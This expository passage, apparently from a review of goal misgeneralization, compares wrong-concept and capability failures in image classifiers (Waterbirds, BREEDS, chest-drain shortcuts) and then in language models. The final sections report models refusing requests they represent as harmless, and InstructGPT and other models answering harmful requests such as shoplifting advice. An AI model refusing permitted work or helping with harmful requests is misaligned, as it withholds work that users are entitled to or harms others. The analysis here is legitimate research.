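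Earlier studies reported that a refit could help even when the refit data were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance of the two datasets separately. In general, the refit improved worst-group accuracy only when its data were better balanced than the training data, and it lowered accuracy on that group when its data were less balanced. The frozen network seems to supply features for several concepts, and the labels determine which concept the new layer learns. Refitting the dog-and-cat network on more poodles, terriers and smooth-haired cats would probably reproduce the coat rule.

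The networks in the Waterbirds tests may have learned their bird features before they saw Waterbirds, because they had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Izmailov and colleagues fitted only a last layer to such a network, without training the rest on Waterbirds. It reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 92.9% when the whole network had also trained on Waterbirds. A larger network pretrained on more classes reached 94% without that training and 94.3% with it. They concluded that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of how well a training method teaches features.

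Results without pretraining support the same conclusion. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds from random weights, and a refit raised its worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%, where guessing would give 50%. On CelebA, which has far more training images, the same procedure raised it from 39.8% to 85.0%. The CelebA network must have learned most of its information about hair from training that also made it rely on gender.

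For diagnosing a particular failure, it doesn't matter whether a network learned about birds from ImageNet or from Waterbirds, as long as it still has that knowledge when it fails. But results from pretrained networks aren't evidence that training on biased labels generally teaches the core feature.

### When a refit doesn't work

A failed refit of the last layer is limited evidence of inability, because the inputs to that layer are often averages over the whole image, which mix features from different places. Chew and Wang found that individual locations in an earlier layer mostly responded to either the digit or the photograph, while the averages depended on both. When they replaced the averaging with a small trainable part that could weight locations differently, the core share rose to 95.2%.

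Sometimes the training itself damages the features. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analyzed a simple network in which the core feature doesn't determine the label perfectly, perhaps because experts made mistakes, and the spurious feature doesn't track it perfectly either. If the variances of these two kinds of noise are $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$ and $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$, the share of weight that minimizes the training loss for the core feature is

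$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

If the core noise has four times the variance of the spurious noise, $\alpha$ is only 0.2. A refit then has to amplify a weak signal, which also amplifies the spurious noise mixed in with it. In experiments on Dominoes with noisier core features, refitting a pretrained network gave worse results after further training than without it. Ye and colleagues put Waterbirds at 0% core noise and 5% spurious noise, so it is an unusually favourable case for refits.

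Kirichenko and colleagues took a texture-biased network like the one Geirhos and colleagues studied and refitted its last layer on repainted pictures. Its shape score on the cue-conflict images rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, well below the 81% of a network trained on repainted pictures from the start. The original network therefore held some shape information that it wasn't using, but closing most of the gap seems to require changing the earlier layers.

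### Controls for probes

Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer for Waterbirds on about 500 photographs, each described by 2,048 numbers. A linear layer with more inputs than training photographs can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so only accuracy on new photographs is evidence that the network already held the information.

Random labels also make a useful control if they apply to whole breeds. Suppose a researcher has photographs of 20 breeds of dog and 20 of cat, and tosses a coin to label each breed "heads" or "tails". The researcher trains one probe to predict these labels and another to tell dogs from cats, using the same number of photographs for each, then tests both on new photographs of the same breeds. If the dog-and-cat probe scores 95% and the coin probe 60%, the representation separates dogs from cats much better than it separates arbitrary groups. If the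 coin probe scores 93% instead, the representation is so detailed that a probe could learn almost any grouping from it, so the dog-and-cat probe's success is weak evidence of what the network had learned.

Another control is to fit the same probe to an untrained network with random weights. Random layers still preserve much of the information in the image, so this probe may do better than chance. If it scores 80% and a probe on the failed network scores 82%, training added little that the probe could use. The Dominoes network trained only on top halves was a stricter control, since it had learned some general features of handwriting.

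Comparing how many labels each network needs is more informative than comparing their accuracy at a single number of labels. Suppose the failed network needs 5 labeled Dalmatians to classify 90% of new ones correctly, and a fresh network needs 500. The failed network must already have had most of what the task requires, because 5 photographs can't teach much about dogs. If it needs 300 instead, it probably learned most of what it needed from the labels. The result also depends on what "fresh" means. Comparison with a randomly initialized network measures what all the earlier training contributed, while comparison with one pretrained on ImageNet measures what the dog-and-cat training added.

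Kirichenko and colleagues compared training methods on the same balanced set of Waterbirds labels. Training only a new last layer gave 93.1% accuracy on the worst group, while retraining every layer from scratch gave 35.6%, so the labels alone were not enough to learn the task. Fine-tuning all the layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet gave 89.3% with the same labels, which means most of the advantage came from pretraining.

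### Correcting one subclass and testing the others

A network could learn the spots shortcut from as few as five labeled Dalmatians, so a stricter test is to correct the label on one unseen subclass and see whether predictions for the others change too. When Santurkar and colleagues refitted the last layer for BREEDS, they used labels from across the new subclasses, so their test couldn't show whether correcting one subclass changes the others.

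Suppose the network trained on poodles and terriers also calls greyhounds and pugs cats. A researcher refits the last layer on the original training photographs plus 20 Dalmatians labeled "dog". The original photographs are necessary because, with only Dalmatians to learn from, the new layer could succeed by calling every animal a dog. The researcher then tests it on greyhounds, pugs and new cats, some of them spotted:

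| Greyhounds and pugs | New cats | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Now "dog" | Still "cat" | The network already represented a difference between dogs and cats that it wasn't using |
| Still "cat" | Spotted ones now "dog" | The new layer learned that spots mean "dog" |
| Now "dog" | Many now "dog" | The new layer became readier to say "dog" without telling the animals apart |
| Still "cat" | Still "cat" | The Dalmatian labels taught something specific to Dalmatians, or the breeds failed for different reasons |

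The test can also reveal a measurement failure that an ordinary refit would hide. If spots always push the muzzle measurement toward "cat" by the same amount, a new last layer can detect the spots and cancel the error. The network would then classify Dalmatians correctly, even though its rule was never wrong. But this correction wouldn't help with greyhounds and pugs, which have no spots. If the network's labels for those breeds change too, it probably failed on all three breeds for the same reason, such as the coat rule.

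A pug is a better test than a greyhound, which is built roughly like a Dalmatian and might switch to "dog" simply because the two look alike. If the pug is still classified as a cat, the network may still be able to recognize it as a dog, because the refit can settle on any weights that fit the labels. When Dalmatians are the only errors to correct, "rough coat or spots" fits.

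## Which failure do the standard cases of subpopulation shift show?

BREEDS and the medical-imaging cases are the best-known examples of failure on subclasses, but neither is a clear case of goal misgeneralization. In BREEDS, missing features cause some of the accuracy loss on unseen subclasses, and no one has named a wrong concept that accounts for the rest. In medical imaging, networks treat a chest drain as a sign of a collapsed lung, which is a good candidate for a wrong concept, but they may also be unable to detect many of the collapsed lungs they miss. The medical subclasses are also mostly rare rather than unseen, so the training data included labels for them.

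### How BREEDS holds back subclasses

Santurkar and colleagues built their tests from ImageNet, whose labels are as specific as "papillon" and "school bus". They grouped similar labels into broad classes, then randomly split the subclasses of each class into two sets. They trained each network on one set, using only the broad labels, and tested it on new photographs from both sets. All the photographs come from ImageNet, so differences in collection method should have little effect.

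They made four tasks:

| Task | Classes | Subclasses per class | Example of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 10 seen, 10 unseen | "Mammal": trained on tigers, ibexes and others, tested on llamas, pugs and others |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 4 seen, 4 unseen | "Motor vehicle": trained on limousines, mopeds and others, tested on police vans, garbage trucks and others |
| Living-17 | 17 | 2 seen, 2 unseen | "Bear": trained on sloth bears and American black bears, tested on polar bears and brown bears |
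| Non-living-26 | 26 | 2 seen, 2 unseen | "Timepiece": trained on digital watches and stopwatches, tested on parking meters and digital clocks |

In most cases, standard networks lost more than 30% of their accuracy on the unseen subclasses. ResNet-50 fell from 92.4% to 58.2% on Living-17 and from 88.1% to 41.8% on Non-living-26. Networks that did better on the seen subclasses usually kept a larger fraction of their accuracy on the unseen ones.

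Newer designs have not removed the problem. When Su and colleagues trained ConvNeXt from scratch in 2026, it classified 57.3% of the unseen living things and 42.9% of the unseen objects correctly, almost the same as ResNet-50 six years earlier. A vision transformer did worse, at 42.5% and 30.3%. Their calibration results showed that the networks also remained confident.

### Could people recover the intended classes?

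A network can't be expected to classify polar bears correctly if nothing in its training photographs indicates that they belong in the same class as sloth bears. Santurkar and colleagues therefore tested whether people could work out the classes from the photographs.

Each worker saw 20 photographs from each of two classes, without being told the class names, and then sorted 12 new photographs into the two groups. The new photographs showed either the same subclasses or unseen ones. Workers were only slightly less accurate on the unseen subclasses, and on Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. The best network, given the same kind of two-way choice, did better than people on seen subclasses and worse on unseen ones.

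For a learner with human experience, the photographs settle the grouping. The researchers hid the names so that workers would rely only on the pictures, but this can't remove what people already know. Someone who sees photographs of bloodhounds and Pekinese will immediately think of dogs, and has probably seen a papillon before. A network that starts from random weights has only the training photographs, and several rules it could learn may fit them equally well. The workers' result shows that the intended classes are reasonable, but the network could still have learned different ones.

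Choosing between two classes is also much easier than choosing among all 17. Suppose a network shown an unseen animal scores the right class above each rival class 97% of the time. If the 16 comparisons are treated as independent, the right class comes first $0.97^{16} \approx 61\%$ of the time. A network could therefore lose a third of its accuracy on Living-17 while its accuracy on pairs fell by only a few points. Comparing people's small loss on pairs with the network's 34-point loss on 17 classes would greatly exaggerate the difference between people and the network.

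The pairs were also random, and each class was paired with only three others, so workers rarely had to tell dogs from wolves or salamanders from lizards. A slightly wrong concept would cause the most errors on similar pairs like these, while most rules someone might form about dogs would distinguish them from crabs.

### Refitting the last layer on the new subclasses

People may do better because they have features that the network lacks, or because they use similar features in a different way. To see how much the network's own features could support, Santurkar and colleagues kept its representation fixed and retrained its last layer on labeled photographs of the unseen subclasses. For ResNet-50, the results were:

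| Task | Seen subclasses | Unseen, before refit | Unseen, after refit | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% | 58% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% | 69% |
| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% | 81% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% | 75% |

With its last layer refitted, the network was 6 to 12 points less accurate on the new subclasses than on the seen ones. Networks trained entirely on the new subclasses did better than the refitted ones, so the photographs contained useful information that the last layer couldn't get from the frozen representation. This part of the loss is a capability failure, because the network either never learned some of the features it needed or lost them before the last layer.

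The recovered part may not be due to a wrong concept, even though the network seems to have had the features and not used them. The refit was far more than quick tuning, and it could have taught the network a good deal that it originally had no ability to do. ImageNet has up to 1,300 training photographs for each of its labels, so the Living-17 refit could use about 44,000 labeled photographs of the new subclasses to train a new layer of about 35,000 weights.

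The new layer also didn't need a general concept of "dog". The unseen dogs in Living-17 are Great Pyrenees and papillons, so the layer could learn weights that recognize only those two breeds. A representation can be detailed enough for this without containing any feature that all dogs share. The coin-toss control for probes, which gives whole breeds arbitrary labels, would measure how much of the recovery came from such detail, but Santurkar and colleagues did not run it.

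Another of their experiments is better evidence that the networks had useful features that the last layer wasn't using. The researchers varied how closely the unseen subclasses were related to the seen ones. With the original last layer, networks did much worse when the subclasses were only distantly related, but after that layer was refit, accuracy was about the same regardless of how closely they were related.

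### Looking for the wrong concept

Even if the networks had the features, to diagnose goal misgeneralization we would have to state a concept that predicts their errors. Texture is an obvious candidate, given what Geirhos and colleagues found. A network that recognized bears by the texture of their fur might well fail on a polar bear.

Santurkar and colleagues trained networks on repainted pictures of the kind that had made Geirhos and colleagues' network favor shape. If reliance on texture had caused the losses, this should have helped. On Living-17, ResNet-18 instead kept 55% of its accuracy on unseen subclasses, down from 63%. The researchers suggested that texture might be an important feature for these tasks. The result is hard to interpret because training on the repainted pictures also lowered accuracy on the seen subclasses, from 92.0% to 79.2%. Still, it doesn't support the idea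 that a texture rule explains the failures.

*Adversarial training* trains a network on images altered to mislead it. Neither this nor covering random parts of the training images increased the share of their accuracy that networks kept on unseen subclasses by more than a few percentage points.

*Generative classifiers* have had more success. An ordinary network learns only to predict the class from the photograph, while a generative classifier learns what photographs of each class look like and chooses the class that makes a new photograph most probable. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compared generative classifiers with the ordinary networks from the original study on Living-17 and Entity-30. At the same accuracy on seen subclasses, the generative classifiers did better on unseen ones, and their advantage was much larger on Entity-30.

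Both kinds of classifier had the same training photographs and could do equally well on seen subclasses, so the training data alone don't determine the answers on unseen ones. This fits both the idea that ordinary networks learn narrower rules and the idea that they learn fewer features, because a classifier that has to model whole photographs has to learn about the muzzle even when the coat is enough to get the label right.

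The failures on BREEDS are therefore partly capability misgeneralization, and the rest are undiagnosed. The refit gives some evidence that the ability was present, though the number of labels it used weakens that evidence. Most of the published results are accuracies, which don't show whether a network treats similar animals alike, and no rival concept has passed a test.

### The classes that the benchmark leaves out

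ImageNet takes its labels from WordNet, a database that organizes English words by meaning. WordNet has its own broad groups, but Santurkar and colleagues found many of them unsuitable for recognizing objects. "Covering", for example, includes umbrellas, roofs, pyjamas, football helmets and book jackets. They removed these groups and tried to make sure the members of each remaining class looked alike.

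People sorted the revised classes more accurately than classes taken directly from WordNet, even when the new photographs showed subclasses they had already seen. Part of the difference may come from overlaps in the WordNet classes, since "covering" and "commodity" share 49 of ImageNet's labels. It is also hard to guess from photographs of umbrellas and pyjamas that the intended class is "things that cover".

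Removing these classes makes sense in a benchmark for vision, but it also removes the cases where the concept is most open to interpretation. A network trained on umbrellas and pyjamas might learn "things made of cloth". It could then exclude a roof from the class even if it measured the tiles, slope and edges perfectly. That would be a much clearer case of goal misgeneralization than a mislabeled polar bear, because better vision wouldn't fix the error.

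A few classes still depend on function. It isn't obvious from watches and stopwatches that a parking meter is a timepiece, and "footwear" in Entity-30 includes knee pads among its unseen subclasses. ResNet-50 also lost more accuracy on man-made objects than on living things (46 points versus 34), although both tasks have two seen subclasses per class. Concepts based on function could partly explain this gap. But Non-living-26 also has more classes to confuse, and objects with the same function may look less alike than animals of the same kind.

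### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

The best-known medical case does have a stated rival concept. In a *pneumothorax*, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" therefore show patients already being treated.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) cases it missed had no chest drain. He then labeled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they had a drain.

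The *AUC* is the probability that the network gives a random X-ray with the disease a higher score than a random one without it, so chance is 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged half of the X-rays without a pneumothorax, the network caught 99% of the cases with drains and 85% of those without. The overall score hides this weakness on patients without drains, who most need a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening and a treated one is almost harmless.

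These results are consistent with the network treating a drain as a sign of a collapsed lung, but it had also learned something about the lungs themselves. It scored 0.77 on cases without drains, where a network that looked only for drains would do no better than chance.

The gap may also come partly from the difficulty of the images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues noted that radiologists often miss small untreated collapses, so a network that had learned the right concept might also do worse on X-rays without drains.

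*Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) reduced this problem by comparing small collapses with other small collapses. It tested *foundation models*, large networks pretrained on broad image collections for reuse in many tasks. With linear probes, most models classified small collapses well when the X-ray showed a chest tube, but none did better than guessing when it didn't.

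In the same study, the models also had to mark out the collapsed area, a task called *segmentation*. They did this badly whether or not the X-ray showed a tube. So on X-rays with tubes, they could usually report the disease but couldn't show where it was, which strongly suggests they were detecting the tube.

These models seem both to follow the wrong rule and to lack the ability to follow the right one on small collapses. Under Shah and colleagues' stricter definition, this is a capability failure, and preventing the models from using the tube would leave them with no other cue to use.

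The probes alone would be weaker evidence. If tubes predicted the disease in the data used to fit the probes, the probes would rely on tubes even if the representation also contained a faint sign of the collapse. This objection applies less to segmentation, because its labels mark where the air is, and a tube predicts that poorly.

For larger collapses, it is still unclear which failure occurred. The network that scored 0.77 could evidently detect some collapsed lungs without a drain, and it may have been able to detect more than its last layer allowed. To find out, someone would have to refit that layer on X-rays of larger collapses in which drains no longer predict the disease, then check whether the network recognizes new cases without drains.

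### Recent work on the drain shortcut

Newer results on this shortcut are harder to interpret than the original ones. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, examined a network pretrained on medical images and text. They froze its image layers, attached 17 linear probes at different depths, and trained the probes to detect pneumothorax on the same public collection. The final probe had an AUC of 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without.

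This gap of 0.028 is much smaller than the original 0.17, but that doesn't necessarily mean the newer network relies less on drains. Pedersen and colleagues also divided the X-rays without pneumothorax by whether they showed a drain. If they compared X-rays with and without pneumothorax only when both had a drain or both lacked one, the drain could not help tell them apart, and even a network that relied heavily on drains could show a small gap.

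They did find what they considered signs of a shortcut. The probes became much more confident about collapsed lungs in the later layers, as they had in earlier experiments where the shortcut was a small, local, artificial cue such as a red square. But their confidence rose to a similar level for collapsed lungs without drains, so the rise could also reflect the network detecting the disease.

The drain labels are another weakness. A program had labeled the X-rays without pneumothorax, and when Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images by eye, they found drains in three that it had labeled "no drain". *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) also used a program to label drains in a large collection. That program had an AUC of 0.84 on a test set of only 60 images, so the study used only its most confident predictions. Labeling errors mix the two groups and tend to make the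 difference between them look smaller than it is.

### Four causes of poor accuracy on a subclass

Drains are an example of just one of the causes of hidden stratification that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues proposed. The others are too few examples, poor labels and subtle features. They point to different diagnoses:

| Cause | Example | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | Fractures in the neck of the thigh bone | Often capability, but the network may also have settled on a rule that suits the common cases |
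| Poor labels | Worn joints labeled "normal" | Capability if the mistakes are random; neither failure if the labels consistently express another concept |
| Subtle features | Hip fractures that barely show | Capability |
| A spurious correlate | Chest drains | A wrong concept, and goal misgeneralization if the network also has the ability to use the right one |

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested the first two causes on CIFAR-100, where each of the 20 classes has five equally common subclasses. After they removed 75% of the dolphin images from the training set, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on all marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%. In a separate test, they mislabeled a random 25% of the mountain photographs, and accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%.

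Random mistakes like these make a concept harder to learn without favoring any particular alternative. But radiologists seem to have passed over the worn joints regularly, and a network that learned to do the same would have generalized correctly from its labels.

Accuracy can be much lower on a subclass even when that subclass isn't rare. In the original CIFAR-100 data, where all subclasses are equally common, accuracy on the worst subclass of a class could be more than 30 points below the class average. Shuffling the subclass labels within each class, to check whether the differences were due to chance, reduced the variation between subclasses by 66% on average.

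In the X-rays of limbs and joints, metal implants made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, and their labels were less accurate than those of fractures, but the network detected them with an AUC of 0.98. The AUC for joint disease, which made up 43%, was 0.76. Metal is brighter than anything else on an X-ray, while a worn joint may differ only slightly from a healthy one. Poor labels could also explain some of the gap, but the result for metal suggests that how visible a feature is can matter more than how often it appears.

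### Finding subclasses by clustering

All of these comparisons require someone to know which subclasses to look for. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, developed a method called GEORGE that searches for them automatically:

1. Train an ordinary network on the class labels.
2. Collect its representation of every training image, and compress each one to fewer numbers.
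3. Within each class, group images with similar representations into clusters. The method chooses the number of clusters automatically and looks for small ones that standard clustering tends to miss.
4. Train a new network with group DRO, treating each cluster as a group.

The method relies on the network's last layer computing its answer from the representation alone. The network therefore can't do better on one subclass than on another unless their representations differ, so a large gap in accuracy means that the two subclasses are at least partly separable.

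GEORGE improved accuracy on the worst subclass of Waterbirds from 63.3% to 76.2%. On three other data sets, Sohoni and colleagues compared it with group DRO trained on the true subclass labels:

| Data | Measure | Ordinary training | GEORGE | True subclass labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, with few 8s | Worst-subclass accuracy | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| Blond or not (CelebA) | Worst-subclass accuracy | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
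| Skin lesions without a coloured patch | AUC | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
| Skin lesions that needed a biopsy | AUC | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

Sohoni and colleagues distinguished two causes of such gaps. Some subclasses are *inherently hard*, because they resemble another class so closely that no model could do well on them. The other cause is *imbalance*, the neglect of small groups, which subclass labels can correct.

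The last column helps tell these apart. Subclass labels more than doubled accuracy on the worst group in CelebA, so the photographs contained enough information to classify blond men. The labels made no difference for the skin lesions. Doctors had also found many of those lesions hard to judge without a biopsy, so that failure looks like one of capability.

CelebA is closer to goal misgeneralization than any of the medical cases is. Gender is a simple rival concept to hair color, and Kirichenko and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by refitting only the last layer, so the failed network already had much of the ability. But the training set includes some blond men, though they are rare, so they are not an unseen subclass.

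A cluster is weaker evidence of ability than a refit. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had tried a simpler form of clustering on the collapsed lungs. In one cluster with many errors, 17% of cases had drains, and in another with few errors, 84% did. The network clearly represented some difference between the two groups, but that difference may have been only the drain, so the clusters don't show whether the network could detect the collapse.

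The clusters can also be very impure. In CelebA, GEORGE found a cluster that contained 88% of the blond men, but blond men made up only 14% of it. When the researchers clustered representations from a larger pretrained network instead, this rose to 93%, and accuracy on the worst subclass reached 87.3%, almost as high as with the true labels. On the other data sets, the larger network's clusters gave worse results than GEORGE's own.

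*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the label, such as differences in how a machine took an image. Their representations may therefore contain little information about the differences that a researcher hopes to find by clustering.

Searches of this kind nevertheless find failures that ordinary records don't reveal. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) reports that, on a large collection of chest X-rays, accuracy was about 90% for most groups but below 60% for some. Dividing the patients by the information in their records revealed no groups that weak. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), many training methods that protect weak groups assume that someone can define the groups in advance, but medical records often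 lack the information needed to define them.

The 2025 search also found a group of 738 skin lesions, only 17 of them positive, on which a classifier was right 5% of the time. The classifier must have wrongly flagged more than 680 of the 721 negative lesions. Guessing would have been right far more often, so the errors are highly systematic, though consistently distorted measurements could also have caused them. The search compared many groups, and the worst group in such a comparison will look somewhat worse than it is.

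### Most of these subclasses had training labels

These searches cannot find an unseen subclass, because the training data contains no images of it to cluster. The medical subclasses do have images in the training data. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues put collapsed lungs without a drain at 20% of the test set.

That share may actually be higher. If they compared both groups with the same X-rays of people without the disease, the overall AUC should equal the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by their shares:

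$$0.80 \times 0.94 + 0.20 \times 0.77 \approx 0.91$$

The reported value was 0.87. In Pedersen and colleagues' test set, which comes from the same collection, 63% of the collapsed lungs had drains. With that share, the average is about 0.88, which is much closer to the reported value. So collapsed lungs without drains may not even have been rare.

If the training set was at all similar, it contained many X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains, all labeled "pneumothorax". These labels contradicted the rule that only a drain indicates the disease, whereas the coat rule fitted every poodle, terrier and cat. The training data therefore included evidence of what the designers wanted, but the network still relied on drains because they made it more accurate on average.

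Such data don't underspecify the concept by D'Amour and colleagues' definition, because a drain adds real information about the label, like the ink around skin lesions. Different networks tend to rely on drains. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier work in which six networks trained on images and text all did better on X-rays with drains.

The medical cases are therefore good evidence that networks use spurious features that improve average accuracy, even when some labels contradict those features. They are much weaker evidence about what a network does when no label distinguishes the two concepts. To study that with drains, researchers would have to remove every collapsed lung without a drain and every healthy lung with one from the training set. The training sets in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, which deliberately strengthen the shortcut, include drains in only 75% of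 the positive cases, so the labels of the other 25% still contradict the drain rule.

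## Do language models misjudge kinds of case that they recognize?

Language models sometimes give a questionable verdict on a case that they can identify correctly. That would suggest that the model is applying a wrong standard rather than failing to recognize the case, but the published examples don't establish this. In the best-documented example, people disagree about the right verdict. In most of the others, the training data may well have included the kind of case that the model got wrong.

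A language model learns in two main stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In *fine-tuning*, its developers train it on a much smaller set of examples of the behavior they want, such as refusing harmful requests. Those examples may leave out a kind of case that appeared many times in the pretraining text. The dog-and-cat network's training data contained no Dalmatians in any form, but the pretraining text of a language model fine-tuned only on poodles and terriers almost certainly described Dalmatians as spotted dogs. A researcher can test whether the model recognizes a Dalmatian by asking it.

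Pretraining also makes it harder to say which subclasses are unseen. Pretraining text contains people's verdicts on cases as well as descriptions of them, so a model may have read that something is cruel even if no fine-tuning example mentioned it. For a language model, "unseen" can usually mean only that a subclass is missing from the fine-tuning examples for a label.

### Identifying a case before judging it

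Suppose developers fine-tune a model to label the treatment of animals "cruel" or "acceptable", and all their examples are about dogs, cats and horses. The model then reads about a ferret in a cage too small for it to turn around, and answers "acceptable". A researcher could investigate as follows:

1. Ask what the message describes and how the cage will affect the ferret, without using "cruel" or any other word of praise or blame.
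2. In a separate conversation, ask only for the verdict.
3. In a third conversation, ask for the description first and then the verdict.
4. Repeat these steps with a dog in an equally cramped cage and with a ferret in a roomy one.

The model might answer that the ferret will be comfortable because ferrets like burrows. Its standard of cruelty could then be fine, and the error would come from a false belief about ferrets, much as spots could distort an image network's measurement of the muzzle. If the model describes the ferret as distressed but still answers "acceptable", and calls the dog's cage cruel, its standard is probably narrower than its developers wanted.

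The third step tests whether the model can reach the right verdict with a little help. Shah and colleagues' definition of capability counts a better prompt as quick tuning, so a correct verdict here is evidence that the ability was present. But the verdict doesn't show why the model failed without help. The model may have had the wrong standard, or it may not have worked out the effect on the ferret until asked.

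A model's response to a request can also contradict its verdict on whether the request is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, and may refuse a request that they internally represent as harmless. Conversely, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, found that leading models often answered requests that they had labeled harmful when asked separately. In such cases the model classified the request correctly and failed afterwards, so answering a harmful request is weak evidence that a model has learned the wrong concept of harm.

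### Helpful answers to harmful questions

An early example comes from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the original GPT-3 continued with more questions, while InstructGPT gave a paragraph of practical advice.

Shah and colleagues included this in *Goal Misgeneralization* as a "possible example". They speculated that the developers had fine-tuned InstructGPT mostly on harmless questions. If so, harmful questions were a nearly unseen subclass, and "give an informative answer" fitted the training just as well as "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful".

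InstructGPT clearly understood the question, since its advice was about stealing, but that doesn't show it could recognize the request as harmful. Shah and colleagues listed only question answering and grammar as its capabilities. A simple check would have been to ask it separately whether the request was harmful.

The labels are a more serious problem, because the people who rated the model's answers may have preferred the advice on stealing. OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that some raters preferred such answers and others didn't. If most raters preferred them, the model generalized correctly from its training, just as a network can learn from radiologists to ignore worn joints. Shah and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether this was goal misgeneralization.

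### Recognizing speciesism without condemning it

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) measured recognition of speciesism, which is discrimination based on species, separately from moral judgment of it. They used a language model to write mildly speciesist statements, such as "My new boots are made from genuine buffalo hide, they're so durable." After three reviewers checked the statements, 1,003 remained, covering 44 species and uses such as meat, leather, fur and hunting.

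Seventeen models answered two questions about each statement: whether it was speciesist, and whether it was morally wrong or acceptable. Here are some of the results, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Labeled speciesist | Labeled morally wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.7% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.3% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.2% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 76.4% | 39.9% |
| o3-mini | 47.1% | 22.7% |
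| Average of all 17 | 86% | 34% |

The models labeled 86% of the statements speciesist and called 34% wrong, so they must have labeled at least 52% speciesist without calling them wrong. Jotautaitė and colleagues concluded that the problem is "evaluative rather than epistemic", because the models recognized speciesism but didn't judge it wrong.

The evidence for recognition is weaker than it looks because every statement in the test was speciesist. A model that answered "speciesist" whenever a statement mentioned an animal would score 100%. Adding harmless statements, such as one about buying a blanket for a horse, would show whether the models could tell them from speciesist ones.

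The word "speciesist" is also a poor choice for testing recognition. Most people who use it are critics of how humans treat animals, so a model could learn that they would apply it to leather boots without itself having any view on whether leather is wrong. Asking what happened to the buffalo would be more neutral.

If the models have a different moral standard from the one intended, it may resemble Western norms. They condemned fur most often (49%), then hunting (38%), leather (30%) and meat (28%), a pattern that Jotautaitė and colleagues noted broadly matches those norms. In another test, four models continued sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. They approved or raised no objection 59% of the time for pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins.

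The researchers also gave seven models moral dilemmas from earlier psychological studies. These results make it difficult to attribute any simple rule to the models:

| Possible rule | Result that fits | Result that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed animals matter less | The models wrote about eating pigs but refused to write about eating dogs | They showed little preference between saving a pig and saving a dog from sinking boats |
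| Most people's attitudes are right | The models condemned fur more often than meat | People chose to save a human over an equally intelligent chimpanzee, but the models had no preference |
| More intelligent beings matter more | Five of the seven models favored a more intelligent chimpanzee over a less intelligent human | The models treated pigs and dogs differently in the writing test, although pigs aren't obviously less intelligent |

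A model might use different rules for different kinds of question, or none of these rules. Jotautaitė and colleagues also warned that mentioning intelligence in a dilemma may have led the models to give it more weight.

### Is declining to condemn an error?

A model that calls leather boots acceptable is wrong only if its designers wanted it to condemn them. Jotautaitė and colleagues considered it desirable to reduce speciesism in models if speciesism is morally unjustifiable, or if society at least undervalues the interests of farmed animals.

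Many people reject both conditions. On a questionnaire where 7 is the most speciesist score, a sample of US citizens averaged 3.6, while the seven models scored between 1.8 and 3.3. A model whose training reflects ordinary people's judgments may therefore have learned those judgments fairly well. The intended concept is unsettled, as it was for the dingo, because some developers might want the model to go further and condemn leather, while others might want it to leave contested questions to its users.

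Meat and leather are hardly unseen subclasses either, since people write about them constantly, usually without treating their use as wrong. Jotautaitė and colleagues suspect that such text is one source of the models' judgments.

A better test would use cases that people agree on. Almost everyone who eats pork would still condemn a farmer who let pigs starve. If a model fine-tuned on cruelty to pets described the pigs' suffering accurately but called the neglect acceptable, while calling the same neglect of dogs wrong, that would be a much clearer error.

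### Leaving harm categories out of training

Developers usually have an intended concept of a harmful request, so researchers could train a model on some categories of harm and test it on the rest. Few published tests do exactly this, and the evidence is mostly indirect.

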